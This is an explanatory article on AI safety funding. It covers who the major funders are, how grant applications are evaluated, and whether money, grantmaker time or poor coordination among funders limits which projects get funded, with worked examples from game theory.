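# Why worthwhile AI safety projects go unfunded: lack of money, or poor coordination and information among funders

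## Who pays for AI safety work, and what it means for money to be the limit

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Some people in the field do technical research, for instance on the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave well. Others work on laws and standards (called governance), test new models for dangerous abilities, or train newcomers.

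AI companies and governments employ many of the people who work on AI safety. Most of the others work for charities or on their own, funded by grants from philanthropists. These grants have grown fast. Donors gave around $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours; in 2026 a single funder expects to commit more than $1 billion. Yet some projects that informed people think are worth funding still get no money, and people in the field disagree about why.

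AI safety projects vary enormously in cost. Some need only one person's salary or less. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by 1 November 2026, averaging about $3,000 each based on the totals in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). BlueDot also gives people up to $200,000 to leave their jobs and work on safety full time. A new organisation usually needs more. The smallest grants in *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving's call for founders, run from $200,000 to $2 million. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the field's largest funder.

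Established institutes need even more money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) records a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The same funder gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Advocacy groups, such as those campaigning for a law, may care as much about who their donors are as about how much they give.

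### The funders in late 2026

Manifund, itself a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, keeps a table of thirteen funders. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026. "Staff" means full-time equivalents working on AI safety, including a share of operations and communications, so fewer people investigate grants than are listed.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Open to applications? |
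|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 | Open calls on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | 10 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15m | $40m | 1 | No |
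| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | 2 | Yes |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 1 | Yes |

The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, without removing overlaps. Coefficient's share is 54%, down from 72% of the 2025 column. The fall depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company OpenAI and had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62%.

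The gap between the largest funder and SFF has grown much wider. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in 2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and SFF about $30 million. In the table, the ratio is roughly sixteen to one.

The money comes from even fewer people than that suggests. Most of Coefficient's comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. SFF used to distribute the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in its main round of 2026 Tallinn paid $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Moskovitz also helps fund Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share one round of grants, and a good part of the money BlueDot gives away comes from Coefficient. A project that Moskovitz's advisers have turned down therefore has fewer independent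 funders left to ask than the table's thirteen rows suggest.

A project that nobody knows has fewer possible funders. Six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Six others, with $710 million between them, had neither a general application nor an open call at the start of November. Coefficient, the thirteenth, runs calls on particular topics but usually finds its grants through its own research. None of these funders is completely closed to unknown applicants. Astralis and Macroscopic accept emails, though Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and Manifund advises people who want money from AISTOF to post a public proposal on Manifund's own site in the hope of being noticed.

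The figures need some care, since Manifund describes many of them as best guesses.

- Coefficient's $409 million adds up two of its published grant lists. The funder itself counts $351 million for 2025, across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The public lists also omit some grants, among them the $160 million for Resolution.
- Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare.
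- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate built on a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a heading that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.
- The 2026 figures for BlueDot and Manifund project ten months of giving onto a full year. The GTR figure spreads a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years.
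- Some dollars appear twice. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. Most of that went into the first Lightcone Commons round, so it sits in both rows.

The table omits some other funding. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a £27 million alignment research fund with companies and philanthropies, including AISTOF. The fund received more than 800 applications in its first round and announced 60 grantees. Manifund's database of past grants, introduced in *Announcing Trace* (2026), listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding over the field's whole history at its launch in August and $3.5 billion by November, some of it marked as estimates. 80,000 Hours guesses that the true total was under $5 billion in mid-2026. If either figure is roughly right, the giving planned for 2026 is a large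 fraction of everything donors have ever given to the field.

### What happens to an application

Suppose two researchers want $150,000 to spend a year testing a way to detect deception in AI models. Their project is good, meaning that a well-informed funder who looked closely would want to pay for it.

The two researchers first need a funder to notice them. Coefficient's open calls in November 2026 cover training, events and similar work, while Project Tailwind starts at $200,000, so their plan fits neither very well. One Coefficient team also takes general applications for work relevant to its own goals. The big funders with no application route find projects through conferences, reading and acquaintances. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), the launch post of a public database of funding opportunities, most opportunities to fund work are shared in private emails and Slack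 channels. If the two researchers are outside those circles, the funders with most of the field's money never see their project, and so never decide whether to fund it.

So they turn to the funders that take applications. A single call can bring 500 projects to a grantmaker, the person who finds, investigates and recommends grants. As 80,000 Hours describes the investigation, the grantmaker asks whether the idea makes sense and whether similar ones have worked, relying mostly on judgement, conversations with colleagues and the results of past grants, and only a little on formal calculation. The grantmaker also asks whether these particular people can carry it out, and checks with their former colleagues or neutral experts because applicants may not be entirely truthful. Finally, the grantmaker considers whether to fund all of the plan or only part of it, and whether to provide more money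 if the work reaches some milestone.

All this takes time, and many applications get only a brief look. At SFF, applicants usually get a full evaluation by first receiving a Speculation Grant, a small advance that any of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an applicant who interests none of the 40 will probably not get a full evaluation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs its own grants programme, funded 42 of 654 applicants in 2025, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that some good ideas lost out because the evaluators could not study them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

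A grantmaker who likes a project may still be unable to fund it. Every funder has a mandate that limits what it may support, and those limits can come from the law, donors' wishes, worries about reputation or a division of labour with other funders. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the LTFF's grants to individuals, companies and policy work took up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund, and the fund's manager began to avoid them. Limits can also appear late in the process, as in SFF's 2026 round, when the organisation that administers the fund declined to pass on some applications that the evaluators had recommended.

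Funders also apply a funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which they reject a proposal. A project can be worth more than it costs and still fall below the bar, because the funder thinks it can do more good with the same money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many good proposals for this reason. Its bar in global health is a social return of at least 2,000 times the money spent. It has no such number for AI safety, and an applicant who falls just short would have trouble finding out by how much.

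Established organisations go through this again each time they want to grow. The blogger Scott Alexander named five well-known groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still had gaps if money was plentiful. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, gave several possible reasons for such gaps in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). The extra work may be below the funding bar. The group may be in the queue for a renewal. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee's room for more funding every few months. Or it may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.

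If our two researchers get through, someone writes up a recommendation and someone else approves it. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman went through 12 days after the first conversation. Small applicants can also get quick answers from BlueDot, which decides on rapid grants in five days on average. Shared rounds are slower. SFF's main round closed to applications on 22 April 2026 and published its recommendations on 30 September. Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August and aimed to recommend grants two months later. Its funders then have two more months to send the money, and those who miss the deadline are excluded from later rounds. Someone who applied in August could still be waiting for payment in late December, unless one of the platform's "direct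 grantors", who can pay at once, funds them.

Slow decisions can do harm even when the funder would approve the grant. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports that the LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but its mean over all years was 54 days, with a few applicants waiting a very long time. Applicants need to pay rent, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) points out that those who cannot get funding in time may take a PhD place or a safer job. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and with a slower decision the grant would probably never have happened, and the funder would have recorded the application as withdrawn.

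### What it means for something to be the binding constraint

A project can fail at any of these points, so knowing that funders have money left over, or that a good project went unfunded, does little to show whether money is the limit. It is more useful to identify the binding constraint, which is the only resource of which a little more would produce more worthwhile funded work.

Suppose there are 100 good projects. Each costs $100,000 and takes 40 hours to investigate, and no funder pays without investigating. Funders have $20 million and 2,000 hours. The money would cover 200 projects and the hours cover 50, so the number that get funded is the smallest of three figures:

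min(100 projects, $20,000,000 ÷ $100,000, 2,000 ÷ 40) = min(100, 200, 50) = 50.

The funders spend $5 million on 50 projects and have $15 million left. Another million dollars would not let them fund any more projects, but another 40 hours would let them fund one more. Hours are the binding constraint until the funders have 4,000 of them. At that point all 100 projects have money, $10 million is left, and only new projects would help. If the funders had started with $3 million instead, they would have run out of money after 30 projects with 800 hours to spare, and money would have been the constraint.

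Real cases are more complicated. Funders can use money to hire more staff, so saying that hours are the limit implies that hiring is slow or that suitable people are hard to find. The 40 hours per project are also partly a choice. Funders who settled for 20 could investigate all 100 projects, but they would make more mistakes. Funders also don't know in advance which projects are good. If the 100 good projects are scattered among 400 applications, and only a full investigation can tell them apart, 2,000 hours is enough to investigate 50 applications and find about 12 good ones.

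Most rival explanations for unfunded projects rest on different beliefs about these numbers. One is that the $20 million is wrong and there is too little money for the good projects that exist. Another is that money and hours would be enough if funders shared what they know; if three of them each investigate every project separately, 2,000 hours cover 16 projects rather than 50. A third is that funders' mandates can leave a project in a gap where no funder is free to support it, however much money there is in total. Some think there are too few grantmakers, so the hours run out first. Others think there are too few founders to produce anywhere near 100 projects. It is also possible that most unfunded projects were never good, in which case there is much less to explain.

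More than one of these can be right, because the limit can differ by the size and type of project. A grantmaker who has 1,600 hours a year for investigations and spends 40 hours on each can complete 40, which moves $4 million if each leads to a $100,000 grant. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, which at the same pace means an average grant of more than $750,000. A funder short of hours will therefore lean towards large grants, and the shortage will affect small projects first. The limit can also differ by type of work. If only $1 million of the $20 million may go to advocacy, and enough hours are set aside to investigate all 40 good advocacy projects, then money is the limit for advocacy while hours are the limit for research.

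The constraint can also change from year to year. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argued that the field as a whole had too little money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its own impact. Its commitments had grown sharply in between, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. The two statements are compatible, though each was also an appeal, the first to donors and the second to potential staff and founders.

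More money may be coming. The AI company Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Funding could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the new donors hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would hit most of the field's large donors at once.

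## The case that money is the limit

People who think money is the limit believe the field has more good projects than its funders can pay for, so another donor's dollar would fund work that otherwise would not happen. This view spread in 2023, after a very large donor arrived and disappeared in 2022.

### The FTX Future Fund and the higher bar

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its funding areas included safe AI, pandemics and economic growth, and it especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its first open call, which closed on 21 March, drew about 1,700 applications. The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to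 *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the staff of its charity, the FTX Future Fund, resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they apologised that the fund would probably never pay many grants it had promised.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, quickly paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" programmes. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and these programmes covered AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who announced the pause, expected the funding bar to rise because FTX's former grantees would now compete for the same money, the available capital had shrunk (partly because Meta's share price had fallen), and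 the field kept growing. The former FTX grantees could apply to Open Philanthropy, but it did not promise them an easier standard than other applicants.

Some readers drew the opposite lesson. One argued that the people, ideas and vetting remained and only the money had gone, so each remaining dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. Another thought Open Philanthropy should spend much more over the following year.

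Karnofsky explained the new bar in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, by comparing pairs and asking which grant they would make if they could make only one. They divided the ranking into tiers, estimated the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and set the bar to fit a sustainable budget. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months went to grants that would have met the new bar outright. Another 30% went to grants that would have met it only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky added that the remaining grants had not been "bad".

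Money was the limit here in the sense that the size of the budget determined which grants were good enough to fund, but Open Philanthropy chose that budget. It looked for a rate of spending that would use up its capital over 20 to 50 years, and it could roughly double its spending and still have enough money for 20 years. A funder that expected powerful AI within five years would have had reason to spend faster and accept a lower bar. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was reasoning more like such a funder, arguing that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

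### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. He wrote that for years grantmakers had mostly told him they had more money than people and projects to fund, but that this had reversed in the previous month or two. If so, donors who had held back should give now, applicants might do better by asking for less, and grants to train or recruit newcomers made much less sense. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and warned that he was passing on what he had heard in conversation.

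One reader replied that FTX had a lot of money and a low bar for grants, so many people started projects or joined the field in 2022 and were still there after the money had gone. Some groups were also afraid to spend FTX grants they already had, in case they had to return them. Another reader estimated that funding had been flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year, which would mean money per researcher had fallen by about 40%.

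Wentworth gave two examples, both new funders. Lightspeed Grants, which Jaan Tallinn helped to fund, had $5 million to give. A rejected applicant reported that 600 applicants had asked for about $150 million, so the programme could fund roughly 3% of the amount requested. The Nonlinear Network had about 500 applications. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) pointed out that these numbers do not establish a shortage, because outsiders did not know how many of the unfunded applications were good enough. Wentworth had heard that far more applications than Lightspeed could fund had passed a bar for "basic promising-ness", which is not a very high bar.

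His second example was the LTFF, which made mostly small grants. This is better evidence, because the LTFF published its figures. According to Caleb Parikh, in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), the fund was confident it could spend $1 million a month on projects above its current bar. It expected about $120,000 a month from donors, and Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for every dollar they gave, bringing the total to about $360,000. That left a gap of about $640,000 a month.

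The fund's managers thought the first part of that money would be especially valuable. In Linch Zhang's fundraising appeal (2023), Oliver Habryka estimated that the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants of his time as a grantmaker, partly because many recent participants in MATS, a research training programme, wanted to continue the projects they had started there. He was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of the applications he had read.

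Donors responded within weeks. By 13 September they had given $1.1 million, which the match turned into $3.3 million, and Zhang wrote that the fund was no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months. The same month Zhang put the remaining gap at $450,000 a month, which is the $2.7 million still missing from the $6 million target, spread over six months. The same accounts therefore allowed Zhang to describe the fund as not very short of money even though it was short by nearly half its target. In November the Long-Term Future Fund was still turning down promising applications for lack of money.

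### The objections, and a middle view

Wentworth's critics pointed to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, whose staff had told one reader that they did not have enough qualified grantmakers to hand out money quickly. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then the only person there working mainly on technical AI safety grants, wrote that all of its AI teams were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant. Most of the field's money came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy, so if Cotra was right, giving it more money would have produced few extra grants.

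Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants because there was less money in total, which is what a funder does when money is the limit. But money and the time to investigate grants can both be limits. Open Philanthropy's own rule was to make some marginal grants only when they were quick to investigate, so it was rationing both.

By one reader's count, Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022, compared with an estimated $46 million or so in 2023. Either a higher bar for grants or a shortage of staff could explain the fall. Coefficient Giving later gave a reason that had little to do with money: it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and in 2025 it was still catching up.

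Other critics thought there were too few projects worth backing, a common view before the crash. In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described a "funding overhang", because the capital committed to effective altruism had grown by about 37% a year since 2015 while the number of people engaged in it had grown by only about 14%. Wentworth's supporters answered that those conditions had ended, since falling markets had halved the committed capital by August 2022, before FTX failed. One reader still estimated that the Lightspeed round had attracted only $2–3 million in high-quality requests, less than the $5 million it had to give, though the estimate is very rough and ranges from $25,000 to $25 million.

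The most useful reply was the middle view that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant can take as much work as a large one, so a funder with too few staff tends to leave small applicants to funds like the LTFF. Those funds have little money, so on this account a staff shortage at one funder causes a money shortage at another.

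Open Philanthropy already supplied about 40% of the LTFF's budget. Giving more would have been one remedy, but Open Philanthropy was replacing its fixed grants with the temporary match so that the LTFF would depend on it less. Another reader thought the real divide was between applicants whom grantmakers knew and those they did not, with organisations better known on average. People at two organisations, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, replied to Wentworth that they could use more money too.

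### From 2024 to 2026

People continued to argue that money was the limit after the shortage that prompted the argument had ended. Around the end of 2024, Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* described his experience as an evaluator in an SFF funding round. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in that round, but it gave more than $19 million and still could not fill all the funding gaps.

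Todd's complaint was more specific than Wentworth's. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, and he guessed that the affected groups had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that the bar for them in the SFF round was 1.5 to 3 times higher. He also listed groups outside those categories that could use more money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had fast-growing computing costs. Apollo Research, which does similar work in Europe, had a budget in the millions and had received $250,000 from SFF.

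In October 2025, Coefficient Giving gave four arguments for bringing in new donors. Good Ventures chose not to fund some outstanding projects. Many groups needed a wider mix of donors, especially in policy, where a conservative think tank benefits from identifiably conservative funders. New donors might notice things that Coefficient had missed. Finally, the field had too little money, since philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change.

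Only the last of these is about the total amount of money, and it is probably the weakest. The amount donors give to climate work is weak evidence of how many good AI safety projects lack funds. The argument about donor mix is stronger, because some grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. If such a group limits Good Ventures to half its budget, a dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Based on all four reasons, Coefficient estimated that it could usually point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants, but it published no calculation for that range.

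By May 2026 Coefficient was appealing for staff instead. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. Scott Alexander could not reconcile this with his view that five groups could each use another $10 million: METR, Apollo, MATS, Palisade Research (which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models) and Tarbell (which runs fellowships in AI journalism).

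Alexander also compared Coefficient with SFF. SFF takes on temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who know the community but may not have years of AI safety experience. They research applicants for a month or two, then move millions of dollars to groups like these five on common-sense grounds. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is harder than it looks, SFF is doing harm and ought to stop.

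Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the last year. The largest funder therefore knew about those groups and was willing to fund them. Wise allowed that the grants might have been smaller than Alexander had in mind. If so, his remaining question is why Coefficient had not given them more.

The old objection that good projects are scarce also came back. Coefficient Giving reported in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that neither it nor other funders received promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. Aaron Scher, replying to Muehlhauser in July, concluded that the field had lots of money but not many strong applicants. Another commenter thought there might be plenty of both, with donors' restrictions and legal costs keeping the money from reaching applicants.

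### Money a project could use, and money above the bar

Alexander had claimed only that the extra spending would be net positive. One of Muehlhauser's reasons in reply was that the extra work may fall below Coefficient's funding bar, which is a different question from the one Alexander raised.

Suppose an organisation that tests AI models has five possible uses for more money, each costing $2 million. The best would produce $8 of value per dollar, and the others $5, $3, $1.50 and 50 cents. The organisation could find uses for $10 million, but only $8 million would go to work that is worth more than it costs. A funder that requires at least $2 of value per dollar would offer $6 million, and one that requires at least $4 would offer $4 million. Alexander and Muehlhauser could agree about all five projects and still disagree about whether the organisation has a funding gap.

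People in the field use "funding gap" in several ways. Skoglund and Jona noted that a charity's funding gap typically means what it needs to keep operating, while GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, used the term for everything it could fund at ten times the value of giving people cash. The Long-Term Future Fund's scoring system shows how much the definition matters. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold. In August 2023 the fund published what it would support over six months at different levels of income, with fictional examples that combined details from real applications. The last column below subtracts the roughly $2.2 million the fund then expected to receive.

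| Raised in six months | Lowest score funded | Example of a grant this level adds | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to try a new way of interpreting models | None |
| $5m | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher | $2.8m |
| $7.5m | 2.0 | $85,000 for a PhD graduate whose earlier training grant had produced little | $5.3m |
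| $10m | Below 2.0 | $2,000 to present a paper that the managers did not think very important | $7.8m |

(Zhang's appeal put the need at the 2.5 threshold nearer $6 million, so the figures are approximate.)

The shortfall for the same set of applications is zero, $3 million or $8 million, depending on the minimum score required for a grant. The LTFF's minimum was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9, so an applicant who scored 2.7 would have received a grant in June and a rejection in August. Under the old minimum of 2.0, the LTFF had never spent $7.5 million in six months because too few applications qualified, but by 2023 enough did. Applications had improved in number and quality while donations fell, making this one of the clearest cases in the field's history of money being the limit.

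The case was also limited to small grants at one fund, and it later changed. By late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* told donors that more money would buy projects similar to, or slightly weaker than, the ones the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected. The fund had money left when it closed.

A funder's bar depends partly on how much money it has, so saying that a project fell "below the bar" does not fully answer Alexander. Open Philanthropy based its bar on its budget in 2023, and with twice the budget it would have set a lower bar and found more projects above it. A more useful test is whether a funder would spend an extra dollar right away without lowering its bar. The LTFF would have done so in August 2023, but Coefficient would not in 2026 if Muehlhauser is right that the money is already available and the grants still need someone to investigate them.

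Todd's estimate and Coefficient's 2-to-5 range are harder to dismiss. Both describe projects that are much better than the last grants Good Ventures makes but are still short of money. But many of these projects are short of money because Good Ventures will not fund them, or because the people running them do not want to depend on it. They need a different donor, so another billion dollars for Good Ventures would do little for them.

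## The case that coordination and information are the limit

Some people in the field think that an unfunded project often has a potential donor who would happily fund it but has never heard of it. In their view, funders look in the same places, do not know what other funders have seen or plan to pay for, and keep their opinions of applicants private.

The argument has four premises:

1. The field has enough money in total to pay for its worthwhile projects.
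2. Some worthwhile projects still go unfunded.
3. Somebody with money would fund many of those projects if they knew about them.
4. Better sharing of information would give that person the knowledge they lack.

If all four are true, better sharing would get more good projects funded, and extra money without it would mostly pile up.

Nonlinear stated this view plainly in April 2023. It had talked to dozens of people who earn to give, taking well-paid work in order to donate. Many wanted to fund good AI safety projects but did not know where to find them. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders, and many gave up before applying anywhere. Nonlinear offered to pass a single application to about 50 funders.

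A few months later the LTFF was turning away good applicants for lack of money, so in 2023 the claim that the field had enough was true of some private donors at best. The claim is easier to defend now. Coefficient Giving was still arguing in October 2025 that the field did not have enough, but in May 2026 Muehlhauser described dozens of philanthropists who hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years.

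Hardly anyone thinks coordination and information are the only limits. The founders of grantmaking.ai built their public database to fix the information problem, yet they wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that the biggest bottleneck was grantmakers' capacity. They hope shared information will help grantmakers do more in the same hours, and that newcomers who write good public reviews will become grantmakers. Anton Makiievskyi, who paid for the site's first grant round, thought in July 2026 that there was too much funding and not enough great applicants. His view supports the claim that there is enough money, but it also suggests that fewer of the unfunded projects are worth funding.

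The argument also assumes that whoever learns about a project is free to pay for it. If every funder's mandate rules the project out, telling more of them about it won't help.

### What funders do not know

The founders of grantmaking.ai think every new funder runs into the same four problems. The most obvious is finding projects that only insiders hear about, which was the first obstacle for the two researchers with the $150,000 plan.

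Funders also repeat each other's work, because they have no shared record of applicants and each must gather the same information from scratch. Applicants repeat work too, filling in slightly different forms for as many as five funders and then answering the same questions by email.

Funders' information goes out of date. A donor usually has to email an organisation to learn whether it still needs money. From the outside, a fully funded project looks the same as one that will close next quarter unless it finds $30,000.

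Finally, new funders rarely hear experienced grantmakers' candid views of a project, because grantmakers share them in private. In a pitch to potential recruits, Muehlhauser said that staff at Coefficient, the largest funder, benefit from special access to private information about grantees and their impact. Coefficient is therefore good at its job partly because it knows things that other funders cannot easily find out.

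Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. A public list would help donors find projects without anyone having to reveal much. Sharing private opinions is harder, because a grantmaker who hears from a former colleague that a founder is unreliable has good reasons not to publish it. When a commenter asked about downsides, the grantmaking.ai team said it had not decided how to handle negative reviews and might show them only to verified funders.

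The database gives each organisation and independent researcher a profile, which they can claim and update with how much money they have left, their fundraising goals and their applications to other funders. Reviewers add their top picks and their reasons. The founders want a donor with $500,000 to be able to quickly find 15 projects that still need money and that several people the donor trusts think are excellent.

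Funders could miss good projects through bad luck alone. Suppose there are 100 good projects and three funders, and each funder comes across 40 of them independently of the others. Each funder misses a given project with probability 0.6, so all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 of the 100 projects on average. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

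| Funders who see a project | Number of projects | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 0 |
| One | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Two | 28.8 | 57.6 |
| Three | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

About 22 good projects get no investigation, while about 35 get two or three. At 40 hours per investigation, the funders spend 4,800 hours, about 1,660 of them repeating another funder's work. If they divided a common list among themselves, they could investigate all 100 projects once in 4,000 hours.

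The real situation is probably worse, because funders go to the same conferences and know the same people. Suppose 50 of the projects are well connected and each funder has a 70% chance of seeing any one of them, while the other 50 are poorly connected and the chance is 10%. Each funder still sees 40 projects on average, but now no funder sees about 38 of the projects, 36 of them poorly connected. A fourth funder with similar contacts would find only about five of the 38.

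### When two funders want the same project

A project can also go unfunded when two funders both know about it and like it, because each would rather the other paid. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either donor learns that the other plans to give, they can keep their own money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

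Suppose a project costs 2 and is worth 3 to each of two funders. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains 3 − 1 = 2. If only one pays, that funder gains 3 − 2 = 1 and the other gains 3. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A would like to wait if B is going to pay, and to pay if B is going to wait. Suppose A thinks B will pay with probability p. Paying then gives A an average of 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p, and waiting gives an average of 3p. If one of these were larger, A would simply choose it. A is willing to leave the decision to chance only when they are equal:

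1 + p = 3p, so p = 1/2.

B faces the same choice, so in the symmetric equilibrium (where both funders follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing) each pays with probability one half. Both therefore wait, and the project fails, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, although either funder would have been better off paying for it alone than letting it fail. Each funder gains 1.5 on average, compared with 2 if they had agreed to split the bill.

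In two other equilibria, one funder always pays and the other never does. The project always gets its money, but the funders need some way to settle who pays.

Economists and sociologists call this a volunteer's dilemma. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) solves the version in which volunteers split the cost, for any number of players. Under their formula, with the same values, the chance that the project fails rises from 25% with two funders to about 34% with three, each of whom pays about 30% of the time. It approaches 47% as the number of funders grows. Splitting the cost still helps, because if two funders each had to pay the full cost whenever they said yes, the project would fail 44% of the time instead of 25%.

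These figures should not be taken as predictions about real foundations. Weesie and Franzen also tested the theory with a questionnaire mailed to students at the University of Berne. The students were more willing to volunteer when they could share the cost, as the theory predicts, but the predicted percentages did not fit their answers well. The game also assumes that funders cannot talk to each other and never meet again, while AI safety funders talk and meet repeatedly.

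Repeated interaction makes it much easier for funders to share costs. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that players who meet indefinitely can keep sharing costs if they care enough about the future, because anyone who refuses loses the others' cooperation. This is hardest to sustain when exactly two players are supposed to pay. In the example above, suppose one refusal would send both funders back to guessing permanently. Refusing gains a funder 1 now and loses it 0.5 in every later round. Splitting is better if the funder values the next round at least two-thirds as much as this one. That condition seems fairly easy to meet for funders who share many grantees.

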